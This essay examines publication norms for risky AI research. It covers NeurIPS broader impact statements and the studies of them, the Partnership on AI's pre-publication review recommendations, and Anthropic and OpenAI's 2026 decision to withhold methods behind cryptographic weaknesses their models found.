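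These two studies are good evidence of which harms authors were willing to name in print. They can't show whether the requirement changed anyone's research or decision to publish, because they cover only papers that NeurIPS accepted. A researcher who thought about misuse and dropped a project would not appear in either. Nanayakkara and colleagues added that too little time had passed to see research change direction, and that most authors had probably written their statements near the end of their projects. They suggested interviewing researchers and comparing statements over several years.

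Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed researchers anonymously online. They advertised the survey through mailing lists, Slack groups and social media, and received 50 responses, about 37 of them from people who had submitted to NeurIPS. Of those who submitted, 84% wrote the statement without help from anyone other than their co-authors, and the vast majority spent less than two hours on it. More than three-quarters believed reviewers had not taken the statements into account at all.

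Some respondents valued having to think about their work's effects. Others resented it, and one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels."

These percentages are only a rough guide, because there were so few volunteers and nobody checked whether they resembled NeurIPS authors in general. They suggest why most statements were short, since authors who think nobody will take a section into account have little reason to work hard on it. Abuhamad and Rheault did not report whether anyone had changed or withheld research because of the requirement.

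### The hopes for the statements and the criticisms

Before either analysis of the final statements came out, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) described what the requirement might achieve and how it might go wrong in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*. They hoped that researchers, who know their own methods best, would notice likely uses and technical risks early, giving others more time to write policies or develop safeguards. Statements from across the field could also show where researchers agreed about a risk, and regularly writing them might influence which projects people chose.

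Their main doubt was whether computer scientists could predict the effects of a general technique, which is difficult even for social scientists who specialise in such predictions. Prunkl and colleagues compared the requirement to asking ethicists to write about which methods are computationally feasible. A weak statement might even do harm by reassuring readers about a risk that the authors had underestimated.

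Authors also had reasons to say little in their statements. Writing one took time away from the paper, and a company might not want its employees to publicise the dangers of its products. Pressure from employers may have affected many papers, because 39% of papers accepted in 2020 had at least one author from industry. The Partnership on AI also warned in 2021 against penalising authors who were candid about risks.

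The 2020 statements support the doubts about early warning more than the hopes for it. Authors most often raised subjects that the field already discussed, such as bias and privacy, which helps show where researchers agree but gives little notice of new dangers. However, three-quarters of theory authors wrote something when they could have declined, and 2020 was only the requirement's first year.

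Prunkl and colleagues suggested clearer guidance, examples, prizes and help from outside experts. They also raised the possibility of rejecting papers with unsatisfactory statements. The threat of rejection would give authors a reason to take the statements seriously, but it might also lead them to write whatever reviewers would find least alarming.

### The checklist and the current rules

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year. The 2021 chairs concluded from a survey and other discussions that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom in how they discussed societal impacts. They introduced a checklist, mostly about good scientific practice, which included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, but it counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page to make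 up for this, but authors could use it for more results.

The checklist is still mandatory. NeurIPS (2026) tells authors that they need no section called "broader impacts" but should consider any potential negative effects on society. The conference now also has a Code of Ethics, which rules out research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Under the code, authors should release a model with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct. Authors who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. NeurIPS can reject a paper that breaks the code, or revoke its publication later.

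Under the same code, every submission should come with enough information for others to reproduce its results. This can include the source code and model weights. These two demands conflict when a model is dangerous. A user agreement is also a weak safeguard once someone has downloaded the weights.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another large AI conference, still has a policy on impact statements, according to ICML (2026). ICML also told authors whose datasets contain copyrighted material to address this in the statement.

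Hecht and colleagues predicted in 2018 that some authors would use "boilerplate", or stock wording, and thought even this better than silence. NeurIPS made this easier by printing a sentence that authors could copy, and Nanayakkara and colleagues found that some did. In their sample, 9% of statements cited the work's theoretical nature as a reason it had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. Such counts would be harder to repeat at NeurIPS now, because authors no longer have to put the discussion under its own heading.

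### Funders, ethics boards and the question of restraint

The idea for the statement came from research funding. The US National Science Foundation judges grant applications partly on their "broader impacts", and Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to make applicants include negative impacts. Funders usually ask about benefits to society, which may be one reason so many NeurIPS authors wrote mainly about benefits.

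Before NeurIPS introduced its requirement, a British funder had required nanoscience researchers to list the possible environmental, health and social risks of their projects. In Owen and Goldberg's 2010 study of the results, which Prunkl and colleagues describe, very few researchers mentioned the environment, none mentioned future effects on society, and most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. Those who went further had brought in specialists from other fields. NeurIPS gave little more guidance ten years later and got similar results.

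The separate ethics review is closer to the work of institutional review boards, which approve research on human subjects. These boards mainly consider harm to participants, whereas NeurIPS also asked how others might later use the work. Boards have long struggled to make consistent decisions even on their narrower question, so the disagreements at NeurIPS in 2021 are unsurprising.

Funders and boards also act before research begins, so a refusal can prevent it. Conferences review finished work, and in 2020 NeurIPS let authors post submissions on the preprint server arXiv during review. A paper could be public before anyone had considered its broader impact, and it stayed public if NeurIPS rejected it.

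The statement requirement by itself asked for reflection and did almost nothing to restrain publication. Authors did not have to withhold anything, and even the 2018 proposal favoured publishing harmful papers. The ethics review did restrain publication, though only at one conference. It led to the rejection of four papers, and seven others had to change to keep their place. Reviewers may also have used the statements to decide which papers to flag, in which case an honest account of a risk could have started the process that led to rejection.

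Reflection could also persuade authors to hold something back, but NeurIPS asked how their work might affect society. The central question in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, what difference publishing the work would make, would have been more help in deciding. An author could describe every possible misuse of a face generator and still not know whether to publish the code.

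## Reviewing risky research before it is published

The Partnership on AI wanted researchers to consider misuse while a project was still an idea, whereas NeurIPS asked them to do so when their papers were nearly finished. In May 2021, after two years of meetings across the field, the Partnership published six recommendations for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It used the term "downstream consequences" for what happens when others use or build on published research. The NeurIPS term, "broader impacts", had confused people. Some took it to mean only benefits and others only harms.

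### From the first idea to the conference

The Partnership wanted research leaders to raise downstream consequences when a team is choosing what to work on, and again later. This could be a regular conversation or a formal approval process, with closer review for high-stakes work. In one suggested exercise, taken from security testing, some of the team invent ways to misuse the work and the others invent protections. Leaders might also bring in a social scientist and consult the people the technology could harm.

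A team that considers risks early can still change its plans. Researchers who realise at the outset that a face generator could help fraudsters can build a detector alongside it or choose another project. By the time they submit the paper, they can only decide how much to release. The Partnership expected that conferences would rarely need to withhold papers if teams dealt with the risks before submitting.

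Leaders should also commend researchers who point out dangers, because those who speak up may lose a funder, have their paper rejected by a conference, or see a rival publish first during a long review.

Authors would report in the paper itself what the work contributes, why they did it, its possible consequences, and how much computing power they used. The computing figure helps readers judge the risk of misuse by showing which attackers could afford to train a similar model. The Partnership encouraged authors to include all this even if no conference required it, because some AI research never goes through peer review.

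At the conference, peer reviewers would assess how well the authors had thought about consequences, and a separate panel from several disciplines would assess the danger.

### How much authors should write

The Partnership's rule of thumb was that the amount of original reflection on risks should be proportional to a paper's contribution. Every improvement to facial recognition carries the risk that somebody will use it for surveillance, and readers learn nothing if each paper describes that risk again. An author with a small improvement can cite someone else's thorough discussion and add a short statement about what the improvement makes possible, but an author who introduces an entirely new technique has to write more.

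This is closer to Shevlane and Dafoe's framework than the NeurIPS instructions were, because it focuses authors on the difference their own paper makes. However, a small technical advance can have large effects. For example, cloned voices might fool few people until a modest improvement makes them convincing over the telephone. The Partnership acknowledged this problem and left such papers to the separate panel. It also worried that authors would understate their contribution to avoid the extra work, though they have a strong reason not to when reviewers value novelty.

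### Why candour and danger need separate judges

Suppose two teams submit equally dangerous papers on voice cloning. One describes five ways that criminals could use its method, and the other describes one. If reviewers judge the papers by the risks they describe, they are more likely to reject the first, and the team that wrote it will describe only one risk next year.

To prevent this, the Partnership wanted peer reviewers to treat the discussion of consequences much as they treat the discussion of earlier research. They could mark a paper down for a thin discussion, but the panel would decide whether the work was too dangerous to publish. Reviewers would then reward the frank team for its honesty. The other team would gain nothing by leaving risks out, because the panel would look beyond the authors' own list. The two jobs also take different expertise. A machine learning researcher may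 recognise a careless discussion without knowing much about fraud.

This does not fully protect candid authors, since reviewers may still refer a paper to the panel because of what its authors admit, as may have happened at NeurIPS. The Partnership left the details to conferences, which could avoid the problem by referring every paper on certain subjects, regardless of what its authors admit.

### Alternatives to refusal

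If the panel found a serious risk in an otherwise acceptable paper, it would look for a way to publish the work in some form. The options included redaction, staged release and giving the code only to vetted people.

The Partnership on AI's web page about publication norms also describes several ways to time a release. Authors can wait until a protection is ready, or until something changes the balance, such as another group coming close to the same result. They can also announce a publication date in advance so that others can prepare, or announce a date when they will reconsider. The Partnership expected these measures to reduce the number of people able to misuse the work and to give others time to prepare, but not to prevent misuse permanently.

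Telling defenders first is harder in AI than in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw can usually report it to the program's maker. Realistic fake video exploits human eyesight, so nobody can fix the flaw the way a program's maker could. A researcher could tell people who build detectors, but anyone can claim to do that, and looking for the right people may reveal that the technique exists.

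### The Partnership's own doubts

The Partnership worried that its recommendations could create a false sense of security. Researchers who have been through a review may believe they have found every danger and stop looking, especially if they treat review as a one-time event.

A published list of misuses could also give attackers ideas. The Partnership suggested that authors write the full discussion for reviewers and redact parts of it before publication. Redaction would keep those ideas from attackers, but it would also give less warning to people outside the conference who might prepare a defence.

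Companies can also use safety as an excuse to protect trade secrets. Technology companies already withheld code and data, and the Partnership found it difficult to distinguish concern about misuse from commercial interest. A company with both motives can mention only safety. The Partnership proposed that authors disclose their funding and any changes their employer made to the paper, but did not work out how to enforce this.

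There were also more ordinary drawbacks, such as extra work for overstretched reviewers and resentment of anything that felt like a mere formality. For most research, the Partnership still thought the responsible choice was to publish as widely as possible.

### Borrowed institutions and the evidence of adoption

The Partnership encouraged the field to consider an advisory body like the NSABB, which reviewed the bird flu papers. The United States established that board after the terrorist and anthrax attacks of 2001, and the Partnership hoped the AI field would not wait for a disaster before acting. It had reservations because the NSABB serves only one country and nobody knows how well people would follow its advice. The board recommended redacting the bird flu papers but reversed that recommendation before anyone could see whether the authors and journals would comply.

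Biosafety levels sort laboratory work by danger and set precautions for each level. The Partnership thought AI research might have something similar, with more scrutiny for work that helps machines impersonate people or makes an activity possible on a vastly larger scale. Conferences would then have a reason to refer a paper even if its authors were not candid about the risks. Levels for AI would have to govern what researchers release as well as how they work, because nobody can contain a published method the way a laboratory contains a virus it is studying.

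The Partnership did not rely on research ethics boards. American boards focus on research participants, and because they oversee federally funded research, they miss much of what companies do. Their rules also include exemptions for research using existing data.

It is hard to tell how much influence the recommendations have had. NeurIPS does roughly what the two recommendations for conferences advise, but it introduced impact statements and a separate ethics review in 2020, before the Partnership published its guidance. The influence of the advice to research leaders is even harder to trace. Some companies already had internal reviews in 2021 but rarely published the details, so outsiders might not know if a laboratory followed the advice.

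### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

In December 2026 two AI companies decided to withhold research without the involvement of a conference. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, but the companies said they "aren't an immediate threat to the public".

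The companies also said that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but is meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. NIST's standards use different mathematics from the systems they replace.

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their findings about weaknesses in cryptographic systems, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, neither the companies nor the government named the affected systems or explained whether the weaknesses break them or only make them less secure than cryptographers had believed.

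The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not say who made the final decision or whether officials had asked them to withhold anything.

The government made its own announcement first. On 2 December, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Cyber Director's office revealed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies said these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It described the discoveries and quantum computing together as "a significant threat" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography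 Advisory*).

Experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should move quickly anyway. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported that these two messages caused confusion. They are compatible if the danger is some way off but replacing the encryption takes years.

### The case for withholding the methods

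The best argument for secrecy is that replacement cryptography unaffected by the attack methods already exists. Someone who finds a software flaw usually has to give the maker enough detail to write a patch, but an administrator can install the new cryptography without seeing the attack methods. Publishing them would therefore help defenders less than usual, and it could show attackers how to proceed.

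The slow migration to post-quantum cryptography strengthens the argument. In 2022 the NSA aimed to complete it by 2035, according to Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022). Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* quotes the agency as saying that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own migrations in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than before, but many organisations have far fewer engineers.

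Even a finished migration does not protect messages that somebody has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later. If the withheld methods would help them decrypt it, keeping those methods secret is the only way to protect the recorded messages.

On the other hand, two laboratories found weaknesses separately, so a third might do the same. Both had unreleased models, which makes this better evidence of what well-funded rivals could find than of what criminals could. AISI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind in cyberattacks, and the gap may be different for this kind of mathematics. Because the companies withheld their discovery dates, outsiders can't use the time between the discoveries as a clue.

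Secrecy can also leave systems exposed for longer if it makes the warning less convincing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that organisations replace their vulnerable systems at a steady rate over ten years, and that attackers would find a usable method on their own after two. If the companies publish the method immediately, the average system is open to attack for 5 years. If they withhold it, the average falls to 3.2 years. But if managers doubt a warning without details and replacement takes 15 years, the average rises to 5.6 years, which is longer than with immediate publication.

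Endorsements can reduce that drawback. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly supported the faster migration. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that Cloudflare had received a briefing and that the matter was urgent. He also warned readers about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", two widely used families of systems. His post probably persuaded some doubters, but it also gave the public a hint that the government had not.

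### What outsiders can check

Johnson reported that the lack of details had led to increasingly dire speculation online. Some feared that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Outside cryptographers could not settle the matter because they had nothing to examine.

The public therefore has to trust people with an interest in the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing at the time against restrictions on cryptographic research by American AI companies, and an immediate danger would have weakened their case. British officials provided some corroboration by confirming the undisclosed discovery and agreeing that it posed no immediate threat. But governments have interests too, and an unpublished weakness may be useful to the NSA's codebreakers.

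Anthropic had been much more open about another set of results. On 16 November it shared work on lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards, with some cryptographers, and on 30 November it published four papers. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper described a possible attack using a quantum computer and the other three supported the security of lattice systems. No quantum computer capable of the attack exists, so publication gave attackers little they could use and let cryptographers test the standards before more people depended on them. Limited sharing still caused problems, because rumours spread during those two weeks, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA.

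Several of the cryptographers who saw the papers early belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which formed in late November. Its 21 members, from universities and industry, advise on how to disclose a break in cryptography, communicate with the people affected and plan for future breaks. Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the members serve in a personal capacity and that the group has not specified how it chooses incidents or whether it has any formal authority. Steve Weis, a security researcher at Anthropic, announced the group but said that it was independent of the company. The group somewhat resembles the advisory body that the Partnership had in mind, but it covers only cryptography.

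The Cryptography Incident Review Group published its first statement, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), on 30 November, before the government or the companies announced the withheld findings. It covers only the lattice papers. The group concluded that the new attack would need far more computation than the best earlier ones. It expected others to improve the attack, but still recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. The lattice papers were available to anyone who wanted to check this assessment.

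The group also urged AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted their attempts and how much effort they had spent. Anthropic and OpenAI could do some of this without publishing their methods. They could also let independent cryptographers examine the withheld findings in confidence and publicly report how serious the findings are. The joint statement mentions no such review. It also sets no date for publishing the methods or reconsidering the decision, two of the commitments that the Partnership had suggested.

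Researchers can also name the affected systems but keep the methods secret. Administrators who know which system has a problem can look for that system and replace it first. Naming a system is an easy choice when it is already obsolete, but naming one that much of the internet still uses could cause more alarm and direct attackers to a valuable target.

Anthropic and OpenAI defended their search for weaknesses by citing Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award. By their account, she argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good reason for defenders to look for weaknesses, but not necessarily a good reason to publish them. If adversaries are likely to find the same weaknesses soon, an early warning is more valuable and keeping the methods secret gains less time.

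The argument is weaker if adversaries would depend on the companies' own models. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to accept that some would, since they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards could also hinder independent cryptographers, much as the filters on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's investigators.
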